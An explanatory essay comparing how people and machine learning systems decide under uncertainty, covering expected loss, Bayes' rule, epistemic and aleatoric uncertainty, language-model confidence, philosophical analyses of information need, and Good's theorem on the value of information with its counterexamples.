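# Whether Machine Learning Systems Need More Information Than They Have, Compared with People Deciding Under Uncertainty

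## Decisions, information and trained models

A decision under uncertainty is a choice whose result depends on facts that the person choosing does not know. Decision theory, the branch of mathematics and philosophy that studies such choices, lists the available actions and the ways the world might be, and gives a number for how badly each action would turn out in each case. Machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now make many such choices. They classify scans or recommend laptops using partial information, much as people do. Understanding what engineers mean when they say, as they often do, that such a system "needs more data" or "lacks context" takes a little decision theory and some idea of what a trained model works from.

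### One decision

Suppose a patient may have an infection, and a doctor can treat now or wait. Treatment leads to a loss of 10 whether or not the patient is ill. Leaving a sick patient untreated leads to a loss of 100, and leaving a healthy one untreated leads to no loss. Losses could be measured in money or days of poor health, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
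|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of illness is 20%, treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. The doctor should treat, even though four in five such patients are healthy. If the chance of illness is p, the expected loss of waiting is 100p, so the two actions are equal at p = 10%, and the doctor should wait if p is lower.

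Medicine has a general version of this rule. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer treated the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease as a main factor in choosing whether to withhold treatment, test, or treat at once. If no further test is available, the threshold probability for treating is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Here B is 90 (a loss of 10 instead of 100) and H is 10, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10% again.

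Doctors have made limited use of the rule. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the rule's thresholds, which look implausibly far from those seen in practice. They note that people often depart from expected-loss reasoning, but that the standard calculation may also get the losses wrong, for instance by ignoring what the patient cares about. If a patient dreads side effects and counts them double, the loss from treatment rises to 20 and the threshold to 20%. Although nothing about the infection has changed, the doctor who was right to treat now has no reason to prefer treating to waiting.

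### Probability as degree of belief

The patient either has the infection or does not, so the 20%, on the reading used here, describes the doctor's state of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this strength of belief a credence and ties it, roughly, to betting: someone with a credence of 20% should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the patient is ill. This link explains why a person's credences have to be consistent. Someone with a credence of 75% in a claim and 30% in its denial would pay $105 for two tickets of which exactly one pays $100, and so lose $5 whatever happens. The link is loose because a confident person may still refuse to bet if they dislike gambling.

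Bayes' rule governs how a credence should move when evidence arrives. Picture 1,000 patients like this one, 200 of them infected. Suppose that 90% of infected patients have a fever and that 30% of the others have one too, for unrelated reasons. The doctor takes the patient's temperature and finds no fever. That rules out everyone with a fever and leaves 20 infected patients and 560 uninfected ones, so the probability of infection falls to 20/580, about 3.4%. As a formula:

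P(ill | no fever) = P(no fever | ill) × P(ill) / P(no fever) = 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.58 ≈ 0.034

The vertical bar means "given". At 3.4%, waiting has an expected loss of 3.4, compared with 10 for treating, so the doctor should now wait. If the patient had had a fever, the probability would have risen to 180/420, about 43%, and treating would have remained the better choice. Because one of the two possible readings reverses the decision, a doctor might reasonably go to some trouble to take the temperature.

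Bayes' rule does not specify where the prior, the starting figure of 20%, comes from. Philosophers disagree about how far reason constrains it. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is coherent in the betting sense, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. The choice of prior matters even in simple cases. Seeing a hundred black ravens in a row raises the credence that the next raven is black under some coherent priors and lowers it under others. A conclusion drawn from evidence therefore always depends on prior assumptions too, whether a person or a machine draws it.

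### What a trained model has to go on

In supervised learning, a standard form of machine learning, a program learns from past cases with known answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe a program that has N training examples, each pairing a description x with an outcome y. It also has a hypothesis space, which is the collection of rules it can choose among, and a loss function ℓ that scores errors. The program looks for the rule h with the lowest average loss on the examples, (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), in the hope that h will also do well on new cases. Such a rule is never provably correct. The choice of hypothesis space acts somewhat like a prior, because it limits what the program can learn from the examples.

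A hospital might train a model on the records of 10,000 patients, each listing an age, a temperature and a later laboratory result. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to calculate a probability of infection. When a nurse enters a new patient's age and temperature, the model combines these inputs with its parameters and returns a probability, say 20%.

Information can therefore be missing from the records or from what is entered about the current patient. If the records include only a dozen patients over ninety, the estimate for a woman of ninety-three is based on very little data, and the remedy is more records of people like her. If the records are ample but the nurse has left out the patient's temperature, someone has to measure it, because more records of other patients will not supply it.

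The two gaps can also overlap. Suppose the patient has just returned from a region where the infection is common. If the hospital never recorded travel, the model has no input for that fact and has not been trained to use it. The hospital would have to add the question to its forms, collect new records, and train the model again. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the benefit of adding a feature with two groups of cases that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when described by two. But *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting the uncertainty estimates of classifiers, points out that extra features typically make it harder to determine which rule is right, especially when they are not very useful.

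Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information of a stated kind would reduce it, and aleatoric if it would remain however much of that information one gathered. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the second. The kind of information must be stated because uncertainty that more patient records would not reduce may disappear with one more measurement per patient. The source of the records must be stated too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes cases in which any amount of data from the usual source leaves the uncertainty about a question unchanged, while a single observation from elsewhere resolves it. A model trained on one ward's adults could be in this position with questions about children.

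Supplying missing information can also make a system less certain. *JUCAL* gives the example of an apartment whose listed features put the chance of a sale near zero. Adding that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance towards one half, so the better-informed estimate is less certain.

### What a person has to go on

A doctor draws on experience of earlier patients, on general knowledge from textbooks and colleagues, and on the patient in the room. Experience and general knowledge correspond roughly to a model's parameters, and the patient to its input. The doctor can also learn more by asking a question, ordering a test, or seeing how the patient is the next day. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone forced to decide at once, since a 20% probability makes treating the better choice whatever its source. The source starts to matter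 when there is time to gather more information.

The parallel between a doctor and a model is imperfect. A doctor keeps gaining experience, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training until its developers train it again. A doctor may also notice that a patient is limping even if nobody mentions it, while a model that works from text has only what someone typed. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information, such as the budget in a request to recommend a laptop. The paper attributes this to users' assumption that the system shares context it does not have.

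People also have some sense of how sure they are, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews evidence that this sense helps direct learning and the search for information. Steyvers and Peters write that people's confidence probably rests on a separate evaluation of the mental representations behind a choice. A language model may not form such an evaluation unless prompted to.

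Many current systems can also seek more information by searching the web or asking the user, but the two are not interchangeable. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about images, using requests as vague as "How do I do this?" The systems scored 55.6 on the original questions with web search, 57.6 without search when the questions spelled out what the user meant, and 59.7 with both. The two-point advantage of clearer questions over search is small, but the explanation is convincing, because a request like that contains no useful search terms.

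### Language models and their confidence

A language model is a model trained to predict text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in a huge body of internet text and adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, to reduce the error. To produce an answer, the software draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher".

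Such a model's input is the text of the conversation and any documents or search results the software adds. Gaps in the training text and gaps in the input are therefore less separate than they are in the hospital's model. A search result can supply a recent fact that the training text lacked, and general knowledge from training can, up to a point, stand in for missing facts about the case. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that, on one set of medical questions, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60 to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening description alone.

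A right answer of that kind may be lucky, so Huang and colleagues use a stricter test of whether the input is enough. They list every possibility consistent with what the model has been given, and count the problem as underspecified if those possibilities give different answers. For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, but learning that it has gills leaves only the shark. In Huang and colleagues' logic problems, models answered correctly once they had all the missing values, so at least in those problems, the failures came from facts the models had not obtained, and better reasoning would not have made up for them.

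A decision also needs a probability. A language model assigns a probability to the words of an answer, and it can also state its confidence as a percentage when a user asks. The doctor could use either figure in the table of losses, but the two may differ. If the chance of infection is 8% by one figure and 30% by the other, they lead to opposite actions.

Word probabilities are a less direct measure than they seem, because they attach to tokens and the doctor wants the probability of a claim. Keeling and Street show how wide the gap is. Suppose a model, asked whether the patient has an infection, gives 50% to "Yes", 10% to "Sure", 20% to "No", 12% to "Probably" and the rest to irrelevant words. Its confidence might be 50%, counting only "Yes", 60%, counting every way of agreeing, or 75%, taking agreement as a share of agreement and denial together. None of these figures includes "Probably".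 Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also shift the numbers, as can temperature, a user-controlled setting that flattens or sharpens the whole distribution. Raising the temperature from the usual 1 to 2 changes token probabilities of 80% and 20% to about 67% and 33%.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the preceding text changes an answer's word probability. They asked five fairly small open models for a best guess and a probability, then measured the word probability of each same answer after different lead-in texts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by word probability also changed. Steyvers and Peters had reported that word probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.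 In Kim and Kang's data, this was true on average after the original prompt but not after the bare question, which suggests that part of the earlier finding depends on how word probability was measured.

A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. The software draws the percentage at random, as it does other text, so a second try may give a different figure, and a model trained on human writing may only be imitating the way people express doubt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models facing hard ten-choice questions stated confidence that averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their word probabilities on the same questions, and even further above their actual accuracy. Still, the stated figure depends on something in the network besides word probabilities, even if it is often badly wrong. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activity inside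 the network just after an answer accounted for up to 38% of the variation in stated confidence over and above what word probabilities could explain, and that disrupting this activity disrupted the stated confidence.

Keeling and Street judge the evidence inconclusive on whether either number expresses a belief. The doctor can use a probability to guide treatment even if it is nobody's belief, provided that it matches how often such patients turn out to be ill.

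It is harder to ignore when people talk about what the model needs. The hospital's model will return a figure for the 93-year-old woman from only a dozen records, and a language model will recommend a laptop to someone who never mentioned a budget. Both systems are still working, and neither will suffer the consequences of a mistake. In what sense, if any, does such a system need more information than it has?

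## What it means to need information

Most of the work on this question comes from library and information science, the study of how people look for information and use it. Librarians have long wanted to know what their readers need, but a need is hard to observe. Afzal, in *A proposed methodology for the conceptualisation, operationalisation, and empirical validation*, recalls Line's 1974 complaint that studies of readers' needs had instead examined what readers asked for or used. Needs, requests and use can differ. A student who has to analyse a survey may need a chapter on sampling, ask for a book about spreadsheets, and borrow whatever is on the shelf. Likewise, a log of a language model's web searches records its requests, some of which may be pointless.

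### A relation between information and a purpose

Derr (1983), in *A conceptual analysis of information need*, looked for the necessary and sufficient conditions for saying that someone needs certain information. He concluded that someone needs information when it contributes to achieving a genuine or legitimate purpose. A need is therefore a relation between information and a purpose, and Derr denies that it is a psychological state. If a doctor's purpose is to choose between treating a patient and waiting, the patient's temperature bears on that choice whether or not the doctor has thought of taking it.

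Later summaries of Derr differ on one of his conditions for needing information. Afzal describes it as a judgement that the information will be effective, while Savolainen (2012), in *Conceptualizing information need in context*, says that the information must actually contribute to the purpose. If a need required someone to make a judgement, a doctor who had never thought about the patient's temperature would not need to know it. Savolainen's version fits better with Derr's claim that a need is not a state of mind.

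Other researchers define needs by what people think. In *Vertical and Horizontal Relationships amongst Task-Based Information Needs*, Byström and Kumpulainen (2020) say that an information need exists because someone considers the information necessary to make progress, and they accept that people may acquire such information and never use it. By this definition, a doctor needs the result of a pointless test she thinks is necessary, but not the result of a decisive test she overlooks. The definition suits a study of why people search, but it is less useful for explaining how someone can fail to look for what they needed.

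The information must also be missing. Philosophers distinguish a dispositional need, such as everyone's need for sleep, from an occurrent need, such as the need for sleep of someone who has been awake for twenty-four hours. A doctor making this decision always has a dispositional need for the patient's temperature, but that need is unmet only until someone takes it.

### What lies behind a request

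Wilson, in *On User Studies and Information Needs* (1981), also thought the word "need" misleading because it suggests something like hunger or thirst. Psychologists divide human needs into physiological ones such as food, affective ones such as achievement, and cognitive ones such as learning a skill. Wilson regarded information as a means of satisfying these needs, and he proposed that his profession drop the term "information needs" and speak of "information-seeking towards the satisfaction of needs". His view is compatible with Derr's, since whatever serves a purpose is a means, but it adds that the purpose behind a question may not be the obvious one. An employee who asks the boss a question, for example, may want approval more than an answer.

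Cole (2025), in *An examination of Wilson's Concept of Information Need*, argues against Wilson that people need information as fundamentally as they need water. He thinks this need sets humans apart from other species. In his account, people are separate from the world and feel alienated from it, and they come to understand it and feel part of it again by taking in data and fitting them to what they already know. Cole concedes that Wilson's view is more logical and intuitive. His argument from human uniqueness is weak, because a basic need does not have to be unique to humans, and every other animal needs water too.

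Still, people often want to know something for its own sake. Borlund and Pharo (2019), in *A need for information on information needs*, collected 87 real information needs from students, school pupils and teachers in Denmark and asked what each was for. They classed only nine as serving a decision, 26 as gaining knowledge and 13 as recreation, including one person's wish to know why planes can fly upside down. Derr's analysis can cover these cases if understanding counts as a purpose. A model's need for information would have to rest on a purpose other than understanding for its own sake, unless we attribute curiosity to the model.

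Even people with a clear purpose may struggle to say what information would serve it. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), interviewed specialist librarians about how they find out what people want, and described four levels of need:

- The visceral need is the actual need, which may be unconscious or no more than a vague dissatisfaction.
- The conscious need is a rambling mental description of what the person is unsure about.
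- The formalized need is a clear statement of the question.
- The compromised need is the question as the person presents it to the library, in a form that suits what the person expects the files to contain.

One librarian recalled someone who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before learning that the person meant a wrapped type of binding post. A language model usually starts from the compromised need, because it has only what the user thought worth typing.

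*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) bases a theory of search on this difficulty. "ASK" stands for "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person recognises that they do not know enough to solve a problem but cannot specify what would help. Search systems at the time looked for the document that most resembled the request. Belkin and colleagues objected that a document sets out what its author knows, whereas a request arises from what the person does not know. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had problems for which searching by resemblance seemed appropriate.

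### Lacking, representing and feeling

Belkin and colleagues begin with a gap that the person has recognised, while Taylor allows for one that the person has not. Much of the disagreement about whether models need information comes from running such cases together. Someone who says that a system needs information may be making any of these claims:

- Information is missing that would serve the purpose.
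- The system represents the lack, meaning that some state inside it stands for the missing information and can affect what the system does.
- The system feels the lack, as a person feels curiosity or unease.

None of these claims implies another. A hospital's software may flag a blank field that has no bearing on the case, and so represent a lack where there is no need. A person may feel uneasy about a decision, as at Taylor's visceral level, without any idea of what is missing. A doctor may lack a decisive fact and feel entirely confident. Derr's analysis concerns only whether useful information is missing, so an argument that starts from it can show nothing about what a model represents or feels. For trained models, that argument runs as follows:

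1. Anything that has a legitimate purpose needs the information that would contribute to achieving it.
2. Models have purposes in the required sense.
3. Some models lack information that would contribute to their purposes.
4. Therefore, some models need information.

There is little doubt that models lack useful information, as the incomplete requests in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* show. But a model must also be able to use the information it gets. For example, a patient's itinerary will not help a hospital's model that has no input for travel. The premises about purposes and about what counts as a need are more open to dispute.

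### Whose purpose?

One objection is that a hospital's model has no purposes. The hospital wants to treat the right patients, the developers wanted an accurate program, and the model is a tool they use. On this view, a model needs a patient's temperature only as a car needs oil. Sagoff reports that the philosopher Peter Singer used the same comparison, holding that a tree needs water to grow properly just as a car needs oil to function properly, but that only a being with experiences can have interests in the full sense.

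Comparing a model's need for information to a car's need for oil supports most of the argument, because cars do need oil. Fletcher points out in *Needing and Necessity* that newborn babies need nourishment although they have no aims, so a thing can need something without having adopted a purpose. Babies do have a good of their own, whereas a model's purpose may come entirely from outside. Developers assign a goal when they choose what to train the model for, and users assign another when they type a request. Once the goal is fixed, it is a matter of fact which information would serve it.

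These assigned goals can conflict. Suppose the developers judge the hospital's model by its average error over 10,000 patients, of whom a dozen are over ninety. Better records of people that old would hardly change the average, but a doctor treating a woman of ninety-three may need them badly. Whether the model needs more records therefore depends on whose goal is meant.

Philosophers call a claim of need elliptical if it leaves out the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example "Mary needs a hat", which leaves open what she needs it for. Philosophers disagree about whether every claim of need is elliptical. David Wiggins thinks that some are not, because with food and water the purpose of avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means. But a claim that a model needs more data is surely elliptical, and people who disagree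 about one may have different purposes in mind.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is one way of crediting machines with purposes of their own. We can predict a chess program's next move well by supposing that it wants to win, knows the position, and will choose a good move, whereas tracing its calculations would be hopeless. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has beliefs and desires, because having them consists only in being predictable in this way. A language model that keeps working towards booking a flight, trying another airline when one is full, would then have the goal of booking a flight.

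Critics reply that Dennett's intentional stance makes purposes too easy to attribute, since one can also describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm. Dennett accepted such examples and saw only a difference of degree between thermostats and people. Even if he is right, the intentional stance may not supply the purpose that the argument requires. Suppose a model recommends laptops in thousands of conversations without ever finding out the user's budget. The best way to predict its behaviour may be to assume that it aims to produce a plausible recommendation, which does not require knowing the budget. The user's purpose is a safer basis for the argument because it does not depend on how anyone interprets the model.

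### Needing and benefiting

Even when the purpose is clear, Derr's analysis may count too many things as needs. If information is needed whenever it contributes to the purpose, then a doctor deciding whether to treat needs a temperature reading, a second reading in case the first was wrong, and every other fact that would slightly improve the estimate. Most people would say the doctor could benefit from many of these facts without needing them.

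Fletcher treats "needs" like "must", as a word for what is necessary relative to some standard, such as morality, the rules of an election or the laws of nature. In one of his examples, Hillary Clinton needs 2,383 delegates to win a nomination because she has at least that many in every possible outcome in which she wins under the rules. An endorsement from a popular governor would help her, but she could win without it. By the same reasoning, a decision-maker needs a piece of information, relative to a standard, if it cannot meet the standard without that information. Savolainen describes similar accounts in research on work, in which a task has information requirements that a worker must meet to complete it.

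Whether a model needs a piece of information depends on the standard its answer must meet. Suppose a user who can afford at least one laptop asks for a recommendation without giving a budget. If the standard is to name a laptop the user can afford, the model can name the cheapest one on sale, so it does not need the budget. If the standard is to name the best laptop the user can afford, it does need the budget. The model might still name the right laptop by luck, so meeting the standard has to mean giving the right answer whatever the budget turns out to be. This requirement resembles Huang and colleagues' test for an underspecified problem. There may also be more than one fact that would let the model meet the standard. The user could state a price limit or name the most expensive laptop they would consider, and the model needs only one of these facts, no matter which.

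With this change to Derr's analysis, the argument still works but supports the narrower conclusion that a model needs information if its task has a standard it cannot meet without that information. Other information that would improve the result is a benefit, which decision theorists measure as the value of information.

Derr's restriction to legitimate purposes excludes another group of doubtful needs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, by contrast, an arsonist may need a match to start a fire, but nobody has a reason to give him one. This seems the better approach, because whether someone needs information is a separate question from whether anyone should provide it. An arsonist who wants to burn down an empty building does need to know which buildings are empty, and a language model that he asks for help may need to know it too, relative to his request.

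Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, proposes a much stricter analysis, in which having a need for something means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way. This helps explain why a need for rent money carries moral weight that a need for a match to light a cigarette does not. On this analysis, a model has no needs unless its life can go better or worse, and Borlund and Pharo's more idly curious participants may not have needed their information either. But an engineer who reports that a model needs more data is not usually asking for sympathy on its behalf, and the report is true if the data are necessary for the model to meet a given standard.

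### Four cases

The three claims give different results for a thermostat, a classifier, a language model and a person.

| Case | Is information missing? | Does the system represent the lack? | Does it feel the lack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat whose sensor is stuck | Yes | No | No reason to think so |
| A classifier with a blank temperature field | Yes, if the decision depends on it | In part, if an input marks the blank | No reason to think so |
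| A language model asked "Is she coming?" | Yes | Possibly | No good evidence |
| A doctor unaware of a decisive fact | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a thermostat's task is to keep a room within a degree of 20°C, but its sensor is stuck at 22°C. The room cools to 15°C and the heating stays off. The thermostat needs the true temperature to do its task, but it is in the same state as if the room really were at 22°C, so nothing inside it represents the lack of this information. A thermostat with a circuit that detects a faulty sensor and switches on a warning light would represent the lack, though in a very simple way.

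Suppose a nurse enters a patient's data into a hospital's classifier but leaves out the temperature, and the patient has a 20% chance of infection. A normal reading would reverse the decision to treat, so the classifier needs the temperature if its task is to recommend the right action given that reading. Some programs fill a blank with the average from the training records, and the classifier then cannot distinguish this patient from one whose measured temperature was average. Developers can add an input that marks the field as blank, but this records only that the reading is missing, not that it matters, because the mark would be the same for a patient whose temperature made no difference to the decision.

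If a user opens a conversation with "Is she coming?", the language model does not have information about who she is or which event the user means. More training text would not supply these facts. The model needs both to give a correct yes or no, although it could avoid a wrong answer by giving neither. If it responds with a question about who she is, that is some evidence that it represents the gap, but it might have learned only that such replies often follow short messages with unexplained pronouns. The evidence would be stronger if the model's question was only about the event once an earlier message had named her. A reply such as "I'm curious who you mean" is poor evidence of feeling, because people write such things and the model learned from their writing.

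The doctor has found no fever, put the chance of infection at 3.4%, and decided to wait. The doctor doesn't know that the patient has just returned from a region where 60% of such patients are infected. If fever is as common in each group as before, then of 1,000 such patients from that region, 60 of the 600 infected and 280 of the 400 uninfected have no fever. The patient's chance of infection is therefore 60/340, or about 18%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the doctor should treat. The doctor needs to know about the trip but, much like the thermostat with the stuck sensor, neither represents the gap nor feels it. Wilson notes that people sometimes recognise a need only when the information becomes available. If a nurse mentions the trip, the doctor can see that this information was missing, whereas the thermostat will go on reading 22°C until someone replaces the sensor.

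## When more information is worth having

The doctor who had not heard about the trip lacked a fact that would have reversed the decision. The doctor did not know the patient's shoe size either, and that made no difference. Most missing information lies somewhere between these extremes. Decision theorists measure how much a piece of information would improve a decision by its value:

value of information = least expected loss without it − expected least loss with it

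The value of information is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. The loss without it is the smallest expected loss among the available actions. The loss with it is found by taking the smallest expected loss for each result the information might bring, then averaging over the results. This value doesn't include the price of the information, so a test with a value of 5 is worth buying at a price of 3 but not at 6.

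### Testing for the infection

Suppose a laboratory offers a test that is right 90% of the time for both infected and healthy patients. As before, the loss is 10 for treating a patient and 100 for leaving an infected patient untreated. If the chance of infection is 20% and there is no test, the doctor should treat.

If 1,000 such patients take the test, 180 of the 200 who are infected test positive and 20 test negative. Of the 800 who are healthy, 80 test positive and 720 test negative. A positive result therefore raises the chance of infection to 180/260, about 69%, and a negative result lowers it to 20/740, about 2.7%. The doctor should treat only the 260 patients who test positive. Treating them incurs a loss of 2,600, and not treating the 20 infected patients who test negative incurs a loss of 2,000. The total is 4,600, or 4.6 per patient. The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to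 4.6, so it is worth 5.4. By the same calculation, taking the patient's temperature is worth only 3.8, because 30% of healthy patients have a fever, while only 10% of them test positive.

With a perfect test, the doctor would treat exactly the 200 infected patients, for an average loss of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 8. No real test for the infection can be worth more than that, so the doctor can turn down one that costs 9, however accurate it is.

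If the chance of infection is 1%, the doctor should wait, at an expected loss of 1. A positive result would raise the chance to 9/108, about 8%, which is still below the 10% threshold for treating. If the chance is 60%, the doctor should treat, and a negative result would lower the chance only to 60/420, about 14%. In both cases the test is worth nothing, because neither result would change what the doctor does.

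| Chance of infection | Least expected loss without a test | Expected loss with the 90% test | Value of the 90% test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 20% | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is greatest at 50%, but the test is worth most at 10%, where treating and waiting are equally good. A doctor who puts the chance of infection at 60% is more uncertain than one who puts it at 20%, but only the second doctor has a use for the test. Being uncertain is easy to confuse with needing information because in many textbook problems both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The threshold is then 50%, and a test helps most in the most uncertain cases. A hospital that programmed its model to request this test whenever the probability of infection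 was close to 50% would test the wrong patients.

At a 60% chance of infection, perfect information is worth 4 and the 90% test is worth nothing, so the value depends on which information is on offer. Two pieces of information may also be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. Suppose that patients with a 60% chance of infection take the test twice and that the errors are independent. Of 1,000 patients, 6 infected ones and 324 healthy ones test negative both times. Their chance of infection is 6/330, or about 2%, so the doctor should leave them untreated. Treating them all would lead to a loss of 3,300, and leaving them untreated leads to a loss of 600. The difference of 2,700 makes the pair of tests worth 2.7 per patient, although a doctor who judged each test by itself would never order the first.

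### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true in general: free information never raises the expected loss of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the idea with a grid of actions and results. Here is such a grid for the patient with a 20% chance of infection:

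| | Positive result (26%) | Negative result (74%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 69.2 | 2.7 | 20 |

Without the test, the doctor has to pick one row, and the lowest row average is 10. With the test, the doctor can pick the smaller number in each column, 10 and 2.7, which average 4.6. Picking the smaller number in each column can never give a higher average than staying in one row.

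The general proof is only slightly longer. Let P(e) be the probability of result e, let L(a | e) be the expected loss of action a given that result, and let a* be the best action without looking. Since a* is still available after looking, the best action then must do at least as well:

minₐ L(a | e) ≤ L(a* | e) for every result e

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all the results gives

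Σ P(e) minₐ L(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) L(a* | e)

The left side is the expected loss with the information, and the right side is the expected loss without it. They are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

The theorem is about averages, so more information can still leave some people worse off. Of every 1,000 patients with a 20% chance of infection, 20 are infected but test negative. The doctor would have treated them without the test, so the test raises their loss from 10 to 100. The test is still worth having because it spares 720 healthy patients unnecessary treatment.

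Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Some philosophers hold that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, a probability based on a little evidence is just as correct as one based on a lot, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer to act on the second. Good answered that acting on more evidence lowers the expected loss, or at least does not raise it.

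Others had found the same answer earlier. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem, including the case where evidence shifts a probability without settling the question. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. She imagined a card from a full pack lying face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, but a mark on its back may show that it belongs to a group in which the chance is 1/5. Hosiasson argued that over a series of bets, a bettor who knows such details can expect to gain at least as much as one who does not.

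### When free information can hurt

Good's proof is valid, so the theorem can fail only when one of its assumptions does. Skyrms points out one such assumption, that the decision-maker is certain of updating by Bayes' rule and then choosing the best action. Suppose a doctor treats everyone who tests positive, and the chance of infection is 1%. Of 1,000 patients, 108 test positive and receive treatment, for a loss of 1,080, and the one infected patient who tests negative adds 100. The average loss is 1.18 per patient, compared with 1 if the doctor had treated no one. A doctor who expects to react this way has a good reason to refuse the test, even if it is free.

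Collecting and using information may also add losses, which Good assumed were negligible. If the laboratory takes two days and the delay adds 30 to the loss for each infected patient, then testing patients with a 20% chance of infection adds 6 to the average loss and saves only 5.4. Thinking can add to the loss too. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The person could work the digit out, but this would be wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize.

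In other cases, getting information changes the situation itself. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is. Knowing this would spoil the novel, so the reader would then prefer the biography. Bradley and Steele reply that such evidence was never free, because having it lowers the value of one of the options. This seems right, but it means that knowing what someone charges for information is not enough to tell whether it is free.

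Schwarz also describes a stranger case, in which a reliable predictor has already filled two boxes. If she predicted that the player would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that the player would not look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The player thinks the two predictions equally likely. A player who does not look will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. A player who looks will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box. Looking cannot change what is in the boxes, so the player can work out beforehand that the black box is worth only 50 cents on average, and therefore should not look.

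Real people can respond to what someone knows, much as this predictor does. Wheeler describes a game from the economist Martin Osborne in which neither player knows which of two situations they are in, and each receives a payoff of 2. If the second player learns the situation, and the first player knows this, the first player changes strategy and the second receives at most 1.5, so she would do better to turn the information down. Similarly, a seller of used cars can lose a sale by knowing which cars are bad, because a buyer may refuse to deal with someone who knows this.

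### Blurred observations and blurred probabilities

The proof also assumes that each possible result rules out all the others. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that ordinary perception may not work this way. They imagine a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so they become 67% confident that the position is even, although it is odd. If the hand is at an even position, they become 67% confident that the position is odd.

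Suppose this person can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for the same bet on even. Before looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. After looking, which is free, one bet seems to have a 67% chance of winning, so the person buys it. That bet is always the losing one, so looking leads to a certain loss of 60 cents.

The example depends on people being unable to tell exactly what they have learned. Anyone who knew their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand was at 53, because only that position produces this evidence. A critic might say that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious for a glance at an unmarked dial, and that they need only show that Good's theorem depends on a disputable claim about perception. They also allow that the person might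 think the middle position more likely. If the bets are suitably priced, the problem remains as long as the person gives each neighbouring position a probability above 25%.

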